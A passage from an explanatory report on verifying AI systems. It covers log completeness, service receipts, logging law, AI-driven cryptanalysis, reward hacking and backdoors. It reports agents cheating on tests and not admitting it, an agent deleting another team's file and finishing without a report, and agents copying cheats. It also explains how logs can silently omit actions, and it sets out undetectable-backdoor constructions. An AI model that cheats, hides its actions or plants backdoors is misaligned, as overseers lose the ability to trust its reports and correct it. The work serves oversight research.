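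Now consider two possible histories of March. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In the second, it also sends email *c* without a grant and doesn't log it. If L(1) and L(2) are the agent's logs in the two histories, then

L(1) = L(2) = (*a*, *b*).

An auditor who has only the agent's log must reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the log don't change this, because they are also the same in both histories. Random sampling doesn't help either, since the auditor can't pick an entry that isn't in the log.

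A single email can disprove the claim, even if other records are missing. On March 6, the agent sends an attachment to a press address. Its log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway shows the email went out, but the authorization server has no matching grant.

The auditor needs a complete list of grants for the relevant period. Zhao describes another email for which no grant survives, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. The verdict on the fourth email at the gateway is also undecidable, because nobody can tell who sent it.

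Zhao's proof assumes that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent them, and that the independent records are accurate. The first assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent entries. But dropping it strengthens the conclusion about completeness, because an auditor has even less reason to rely on a log if the party keeping it can lie in more ways. The second assumption matters more, because if the mail gateway can miss an email, a match between its records and the agent's log doesn't show that every email had approval.

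### Receipts from the service

A firm can run its own mail gateway, but that gateway is still under the operator's control. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, would have the outside services that an agent uses keep the second record. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. The agent calls a service, such as a payment company, and presents an authorization token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from swapping in another key.
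2. The service checks the token and performs or refuses the action.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

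The agent and its operator don't have the service's signing key, so they can't forge or alter a receipt. This protects an owner who pays another company to run the agent, whether the model or the company is dishonest. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, and each signed receipt was 467 bytes, so time and size shouldn't prevent services from using receipts. However, a receipt holds only hashes of what the agent sent and received, so an owner who wants to read an email needs a copy from somewhere else.

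A larger problem is that the services have to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says services currently have no reason to join. If only some joined, an adversarial model could use the ones that hadn't. The owner would see no receipts and couldn't tell whether the agent had done nothing or had used services that don't issue them.

A service may also collude with the operator. It could sign a receipt for something that never happened or fail to issue one for something that did, and the owner couldn't detect this from that service's receipts alone. Comparing receipts from several services can help. For example, a purchase might involve both a shop and a payment company, so a receipt from only one of them would be suspicious. If every service involved colludes, the owner has no trustworthy receipts to compare.

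Sello's first version doesn't guarantee that an owner's search of the log returns every genuine receipt. The log's operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, each with a valid proof that it is in the log. The owner could avoid this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish in several independent logs.

### Actions that pass neither witness

Each second writer records only some of an agent's actions. If an agent deletes a file on its own machine, it calls no outside service, so Sello produces no receipt, though Dai and colleagues' ledger would record the change. An action that bypasses both systems leaves no evidence in either.

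Dai and colleagues dealt with this by confining each of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the program recording model traffic. No attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. The log's completeness therefore depends on the sandbox holding, because a model that breaks out may also bypass the recording program. Network taps on a data centre similarly depend on there being no untapped cable.

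HANSARD's witnesses watch five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. Each witness numbers the events on its channel. If entry 44 arrives straight after entry 42, the system immediately raises an alarm about entry 43. But a dishonest witness could ignore an event before numbering it, which would leave no gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that an investigator can expose such a witness only by comparing its record with one that another organisation controls.

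HANSARD also calls for the operator to publish, before the agents start work, a sealed list of the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that don't. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared. HANSARD is an untested design, but this part would be easy to adopt.

A second writer can also accurately record a false statement by the agent, so checking whether a reported repair worked requires other evidence, such as an exit code.

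### Why seal the log as well?

Sealing is still useful, because many disputes concern records that were accurate at first but that somebody later has a reason to change. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's live database, after which people disagree about which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. If the recorder captured those facts at the time, a sealed log prevents anyone from quietly revising them.

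The second writer's record also needs to be sealed, because an operator that controlled both records could otherwise wait until after an incident and rewrite them to match. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues chained their ledger and had a public service timestamp the latest entry, and Sello's receipts go into a transparency log.

Someone can cut a hash-chained log short without recalculating any hashes, because the first 900 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain also form a valid chain. To notice, a verifier would need the latest hash or an entry count from elsewhere. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biological risks, has a hash-chained log but doesn't yet run an outside store for the latest hash, so its administrators could shorten the log this way.

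An auditor who has that hash still doesn't have the entries, so *Agent Flight Recorder* requires a separate agreement about who stores the full records and when they must hand them over. If the operator destroys the records, the auditor can prove that the operator committed to something but not what it was.

### What the law and draft standards require

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically. The duty applies from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was originally August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed it, the National Law Review reports.

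The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to a system, and monitor it in use. Among high-risk systems, the law lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Those logs must record details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs or a second record. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. An investigator may therefore have to rely on records held by the company under investigation.

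Meeting the Act's recording duty may not satisfy its separate requirement for human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of Article 12 yet lack the information an overseer needs to reach a decision. Technical standards may eventually add detail. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI logging was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

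*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) contains the rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with a draft of its own, which keeps this rule. Zhao notes that such a draft is still work in progress and creates no legal duty.

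The draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent's identity, the action it requested and whether the system allowed it. Zhao points out that the list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet the minimum, pass every integrity check and still not show where a confidential document went. The July version recommends comparing events across agents, tools and services, which could add a second writer's record to the audit. However, it doesn't require any of those records to be independent of the operator.

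Another proposal submitted to the IETF goes further, calling for evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation and in which omissions are detectable. Zhao recommends guidance under which each deployment names a second writer for every type of consequential action and routinely compares the two records. Figuera hopes that regulators will specify a receipt format under Article 12, which would give services a reason to issue receipts. In the meantime, Zhao advises buyers offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask the seller which record the agent doesn't write.

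## Will the cryptography hold against AI that does cryptanalysis?

A second writer's record still needs a cryptographic seal, which works only while nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions. Cryptographers can't prove that these tasks are hard, so they trust schemes that have survived years of attempts to break them. Programmers must also implement the schemes correctly. In 2026, AI systems weakened some schemes and found mistakes in the code implementing others.

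### What each tool rests on

To forge an RSA signature, an attacker would normally have to find the two large primes that multiply to a public number. With elliptic-curve signatures, the attacker has to find a secret number d from the public key Q = dP, which is a known point P added to itself d times.

*Pairings* are functions on certain elliptic curves that let a verifier check products of hidden numbers. They make very short proofs possible. Proofs in Groth16, a widely used zero-knowledge proof system, contain three curve points, and proofs in KZG, a polynomial commitment, contain one. The newer schemes use *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is hard to find the grid point closest to a given position.

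| Tool | What it rests on | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chains, Merkle trees, hash commitments, keyed hashes | Hash functions such as SHA-256 | No known way |
| Most signatures on logs, models and tree heads | Elliptic curves or RSA | Yes |
| Most chip attestations | Elliptic curves, with RSA in some manufacturers' certificates | Yes |
| Groth16 proofs and KZG commitments | Pairings on elliptic curves | Yes |
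| Proofs that use Merkle trees, such as Sable's | Hash functions | No known way |
| ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM key exchange | Structured lattices | No practical way known |
| SLH-DSA signatures | Hash functions | No known way |

The last two rows are post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. A quantum computer would speed up guessing the input of a 256-bit hash, but the search would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

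A broken signature scheme lets an attacker sign false records. A broken pairing lets a prover convince a verifier of false statements, although old Groth16 proofs would still reveal nothing about the secret weights. Broken encryption also exposes any past messages that an eavesdropper stored. These may include the message in which a developer, after checking an enclave's attestation, sends the enclave the key to a model's weights.

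### The lattice attack of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *module lattices*, whose repeating algebraic structure keeps keys small. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a quantum attack on lattice problems with this kind of structure, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography, as Martin reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

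The attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time. For a lattice made of a fixed number of components, each of size n, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. If n doubles from 256 to 512, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

Those figures leave out constants, which are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Older attacks need vastly less work and are already infeasible. Growth in n favours the new attack, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k.

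CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also says Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. Separately, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, has led to attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster on ordinary computers.

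NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already criticised the theory behind structured lattices, arguing that "no expert today would advocate relying on ideal lattices", the simplest structured kind, as a foundation for security. The November attack gives that warning more weight because it exploits algebraic structure, though ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more complicated structured lattices.

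The results are no reason to delay using ML-DSA to sign logs or model weights. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support and encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid might combine an ML-DSA signature with an elliptic-curve signature. The verifier must require both, because if either one is enough, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme.

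Larger signatures take more space, but the increase is manageable. An elliptic-curve signature usually takes 64 bytes, and the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627. If a 467-byte receipt like those in Figuera's Sello carries a 64-byte signature now, it would grow to about 5 kilobytes. The difference would hardly matter for a log that signs one Merkle root for every hundred entries.

### The unpublished discoveries

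Two days after Anthropic released the lattice papers, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Their joint statement, published by the NSA, says the advances don't present "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

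On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptographic weaknesses that researchers at the two companies had separately found while testing unreleased models. A software patch can't remove the weaknesses because they are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

None of these statements names an algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for most elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography. It accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or the larger curve P-384, as a temporary measure.

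The list alone is weak evidence. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett 2026) notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects other hints, including Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, in the loose sense cryptographers give the word. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

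In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed a mathematical weakness, so the case for calm now depends on how practical the attack is. P-256 is the best-supported guess for what is affected, and there is less evidence that RSA is.

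If the guess is right, some oversight tools would be affected more than others. Intel's enclaves sign attestations with P-256, while AMD's SEV-SNP uses P-384. Sigstore also uses P-256 by default for its short-lived model-signing keys. Most pairing-based cryptography uses groups of about 256 bits, according to Valsorda, so short proofs could also be at risk. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) leaves open whether pairings are affected, because no public paper describes the weakness.

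Hash chains and Merkle trees don't depend on these curves. A forger who worked out an operator's signing key could sign a different log, but it wouldn't match a hash an outsider had copied earlier. Proofs like Sable's would still hold, and the rerun in a re-execution scheme would still work, though the network taps would need new signatures.

An adversarial model gains more from such a weakness than from most flaws in a log. Keeping the signing key on another machine doesn't help if the model can calculate the key from public data. Unreleased models at the two companies found these weaknesses, and the logs of such models most need protection. After finding a weakness, a model would still need enough computing power to carry out the forgery, and nobody has published how much that is.

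### RSA key lengths and hash functions

Short RSA keys are a more familiar danger. In February 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with the open-source program CADO-NFS. Based on the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key roughly 230 billion times as much.

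NIST has disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys since the end of 2013, and an overseer should reject them too. On ordinary computers, this method is far from able to break keys of 2,048 bits or more. The formula covers only published methods, so it can't rule out a faster attack among the undisclosed discoveries.

Hash functions have fared better than signature schemes in 2026. Anthropic's published attacks concern lattice schemes and a weakened version of AES, a cipher for encrypting data. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for contains no hash functions, but it covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, so a hash function wouldn't necessarily be on it. In 2024, human researchers produced a collision for a version of SHA-256 reduced to 31 of its 64 steps. That leaves a large margin, but only against known methods, and no one has proved SHA-256 secure.

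Every log design here already relies on a hash function, so SLH-DSA adds no new mathematical problem for an attacker to solve. Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, which is too much for every log entry but acceptable for a weekly checkpoint or a model release.

### Flaws in proof systems

A proof system can fail even if its hash function and curves are sound. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed this in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) for the Fiat–Shamir version of a popular protocol built on sumcheck, in which a hash replaces the verifier's random challenges. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a program for which the verifier accepts a false output.

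They went further and showed that, given any program, they could write another that behaves identically on every input but for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of any output. Testing the program therefore wouldn't reveal the problem. Replacing the hash function wouldn't solve it either, because someone could write a new program to suit the replacement.

Designers usually calculate security as if the hash were a perfectly random function, as Solberg does for Sable. The 2025 result shows that this calculation can give false assurance when the prover chooses the program. It doesn't show that anyone can forge proofs for an ordinary neural network whose design both sides fixed in advance. An overseer should therefore inspect the exact program that the proof covers, and not accept a program from the operator just because it gives the right answers.

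Ordinary programming mistakes are more common. *SoK: What Don't We Know? Understanding Security Vulnerabilities in SNARKs* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 known vulnerabilities in SNARK systems. Most were in the circuits, which are the lists of arithmetic conditions that a correct computation must satisfy. Nearly all of these circuit vulnerabilities arose because the programmer had left out a condition, in which case the proof system correctly proves an incomplete statement. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found 36 public implementations, covering 12 proof systems, that carried out the Fiat–Shamir step unsafely.

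Such a flaw can last for years. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a mistake in its proof system that would have let someone create counterfeit coins, and one of its cryptographers discovered it in 2018. The developers found no sign that anyone had used it, but they couldn't be certain because a zero-knowledge proof hides the details that would reveal a forgery. An overseer who discovered a similar flaw would have to doubt every proof the faulty software had accepted.

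AI systems are now finding mistakes in the software that all these tools depend on. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, fixed twelve vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all twelve. Experts had examined that code for decades. Software for proving AI computations is much newer and far fewer people have read it, so it probably contains more undiscovered mistakes.

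### What machine-checked code can rule out

Programmers can remove whole classes of mistakes by proving that code matches a mathematical description and having a computer check the proof. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues did this in *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019). Their software generates fast arithmetic for elliptic curves together with a proof that the results are right. Google uses the generated code in the encryption library that Chrome uses.

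That code covers P-256 and Curve25519, the curve behind Ed25519. If Valsorda's inference is correct, Chrome has been running proven arithmetic on curves that are weaker than previously thought. The proof is still valid because it establishes only that the program multiplies and adds correctly, not that the curve is hard to break.

FlashProve has a proven protocol but no proof that its running code implements that protocol. A complete guarantee would need a proof of the protocol, a proof that the verifier's code implements it, and a circuit that accurately describes the model. The first two are feasible because a verifier is a fairly small program. Checking the circuit also requires someone to decide what counts as a correct description of the model.

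AI should make these proofs easier to produce, since models can now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Developers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because a small program checks whether each proof is valid. A person still has to read the statement being proved, because a model could deliberately weaken a verifier by supplying a valid proof of a slightly weaker statement.

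### Shorter lives and faster repairs

HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, is the clearest evidence that AI can shorten a scheme's life. It had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's researchers had significantly weakened it using the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model developed and checked the attack over about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), which gives these estimates of the work needed to break each version:

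| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack in the first row now takes about 67 million times less work. Attacking either of the larger versions is still impractical. CyberScoop describes the effect as halving HAWK's key strength, but the exponents fall by 28 to 41 percent, somewhat less than half. Restoring the lost strength would still have required much larger keys, which removed most of HAWK's appeal.

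Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, although Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June. PostQuantum estimates that a publishable result of this kind costs roughly $100,000 and takes a week of work. At that price, many more schemes will face serious attacks than human cryptographers had time for.

Schemes become trustworthy by surviving attacks, and AI can supply far more of them. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers strengthen the case for lattice cryptography. CIRG treats the failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" for their security. AI can also settle old suspicions. The NSA supplied the unexplained starting numbers for the P-256 family of curves, and many cryptographers feared a hidden backdoor. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reported in October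 that Anthropic's researchers had cleared this up, though P-256 came under suspicion for a different reason less than two months later.

HAWK's failure did little damage because nobody had built products on it, and its users could choose another scheme. Replacing P-256 in deployed equipment takes much longer. A chip that signs attestations with an elliptic curve may need new firmware or hardware, along with new certificates from its manufacturer. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

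Post-quantum signatures are also less widely deployed than post-quantum encryption. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, but Valsorda says ML-DSA is nowhere near as widely available for certificates. He adds that authentication becomes secure only once verifiers no longer trust any vulnerable key. An audit system that accepts new ML-DSA signatures but still accepts old P-256 ones therefore has little added protection against forgery.

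Whether defenders benefit will therefore depend partly on how quickly they can replace a scheme, and also on what the AI companies publish. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the ability to replace schemes quickly as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. CIRG asks the companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent, because a failed attack gives others a reason for confidence only if they know about it. Such reporting may become harder. Soghoian cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and has proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues.

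### Renewing old signatures and commitments

Suppose a firm signs a log with P-256 in 2026, and a dispute about the log reaches court in 2031, after P-256 signatures have become easy to forge. The signature still verifies, but it no longer proves that the firm signed the log in 2026, because someone could have forged it the week before and backdated it.

The firm can prevent this by renewing the signature while P-256 is still secure. A timestamping service hashes the log, the old signature and the current date together, then signs the hash with a stronger scheme such as ML-DSA. In 2031, the court can check the newer signature to confirm that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. *Evidence Record Syntax*, an internet standard from 2007, specifies a procedure like this. Saved proofs of computation must also be renewed if they depend on pairings. Renewal is useless after the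 scheme has failed, so the firm could act too late if the public doesn't know which scheme is failing.

A weakened hash function takes more work to deal with, because a new timestamp on an old hash still depends on the old hash function. Renewal requires the record keeper to hash the original data again with a stronger function, which is impossible if the data is gone.

Advances in cryptanalysis usually endanger new records before old ones. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to construct both files together and couldn't have matched a file that already existed. An operator with a similar attack on SHA-256 could prepare two versions of a log entry, record their shared hash and decide later which version to show. An honest entry from years earlier would still be safe until someone found a way to match an existing entry's hash, which is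 harder.

To renew a commitment, its owner publishes a second commitment to the same data under a stronger scheme, and later has to open both to the same contents. An outsider can timestamp the old commitment, but that only proves when it was made, and the owner may still be able to open it to different contents if the old scheme fails. A dishonest owner might avoid renewing to keep that option, so an agreement that relies on commitments should require the owner to renew them.

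Nobody can renew secrecy in this way. Sello publishes encrypted receipts in a transparency log, where anyone can copy them and wait for the encryption to fail. Likewise, if a developer sends the key to its weights under an elliptic-curve scheme, someone can record the transmission, and a later switch to ML-KEM won't protect the recorded key.

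## Does an authentic reward or test score measure the right thing?

Cryptography can show that a score came from a stated process, but not that the process measures what people want. Sceptics of these tools say this is the hardest problem, and that it would remain even if every signature were sound, every chip worked as its maker promised, and nobody had tampered with the grader.

Training makes this problem worse. A signature or proof establishes that the reported score is the one the grader gave, but training searches for outputs with high scores, and the grader overrates some of those. If a score is the sum of real value and grading error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. At 8 points above average, the expected error is 4 points, so stronger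 selection widens the gap between score and value even though every score is authentic.

Some builders concede this. Liao and colleagues exclude the quality of the reward model's judgement from what VRMaaS claims to prove.

### A genuine reward for the wrong behaviour

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

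Imagine the same task in a training run that rewards the agent for the space it frees:

1. The agent deletes the file.
2. A grader on a separate machine measures the disk and correctly finds 9,100 megabytes of new free space.
3. The grader awards full marks and signs the score together with a hash of the agent's output and a one-time number.
4. The trainer checks the signature, the hash and the number, and all three are valid. The optimiser then adjusts the weights.

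A second writer's record would confirm the deletion, and rerunning the training step would reproduce the update. But the model has still learned to delete large files without finding out who needs them. An attempt that asked the other team first and freed less space would have scored lower, and training would have made the model less likely to ask first.

This is reward hacking, because the agent left the scoring process intact. Protecting the reward channel stops an agent from falsifying the measurement, so it would not have prevented this behavior.

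### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went public in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
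| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing forbidden boundaries, so its figures cover more than reward hacking in the sense used here. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent. With margins of error this wide, the order of the best models is uncertain, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

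Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of attempts, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Only 26.1 percent of attempts were honest successes, and for some models the honest success rate was as little as a fifth of the reported one. The grader worked as designed, since it checked for the right answer and the models had supplied it. A proof of the 41.5 percent score would therefore have been valid.

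Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more after receiving instructions against it.

Government testers have found the same problem. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information the test wasn't meant to give it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

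Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

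That last result matters for anyone who keeps shared logs. An accurate record of a failed cheat helps auditors, but other agents may also learn how to cheat from it. Auditors need access to such records, but the agents doing the work probably shouldn't have it.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can make a model's test scores misleading without tampering with the tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants to learn how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

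In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. Backdoored training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, its holder can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in two settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

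One construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from people who can do no more than send the model inputs and see its answers. The trainer adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the answer. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly find an input that triggers it, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who examines the weights might notice the extra component but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

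The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data, but it covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. One of these computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution, then learns the weights wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input moves each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, terms of 1.6 and −0.3 add up to 1.3, so the answer is +1. After the reversal, the terms add up to −1.3, so the answer is −1.

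Anyone who could efficiently tell the two distributions apart could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard, so strong cryptography protects the attacker here. The quantum attack of November 2026 doesn't help the defender, because it works on lattices with extra algebraic structure and this proof relies on general lattices.

The usual checks would all pass. If the trainer signs the backdoored weights or commits to them, the hash matches because those are the weights it chose. The model does as well on ordinary test data as an honestly trained one, so a proved score would be high and correct. A proof of inference would confirm that the backdoored model approved the loan.

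A proof of training could pass even if the trainer planted a backdoor. In the one-layer construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say the verifier would have to supply those numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The same requirement applies to any scheme in which a developer commits to its own starting weights. Meeting it helps only when the customer already knows which algorithm to run and is just renting computing power.

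Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged, although a customer who tried to train it might well become suspicious.

### How far the theorem reaches

A one-layer network is much simpler than a modern language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the stronger guarantee relied on weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a finished commercial model doesn't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the method to modern image classifiers. Other researchers have covered language models in theory, using a form of program obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use.

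The 2022 result also had a weakness that its proof didn't address. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can fool one of the one-layer networks more effectively than the key's holder can. Many networks give wrong answers after small, carefully chosen changes to their inputs, even without a backdoor, so a backdoor matters only if it gives its owner an extra advantage.

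Their own construction does give that advantage, and it works for deep networks. Whoever holds the key can find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, while nobody else can feasibly find one. The backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help someone tell which they had received. But the construction requires a network that begins with a fixed random layer that compresses its input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, which is not how large language models are built.

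Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn to recognise a secret trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A trigger too complex for the defender to learn is therefore also too complex for the model. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, and both stayed at chance when the trigger was cryptographically hard.

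That is reassuring if the attacker is an outsider who slips mislabelled data into a training set, though the defender still needs to obtain examples of the trigger. It does not help against a dishonest developer, who can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

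They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. If you want 3 + 4 modulo 10 but suspect that someone has corrupted that sum, you can pick a random number, say 6, and ask the program for 3 + 6, which is 9, and 4 − 6, which is 8 modulo 10. You then ask for 9 + 8, which is 7, and you have the answer without asking for 3 + 4. All three replies are right about 61 percent of the time, so if you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, it will almost certainly be correct.

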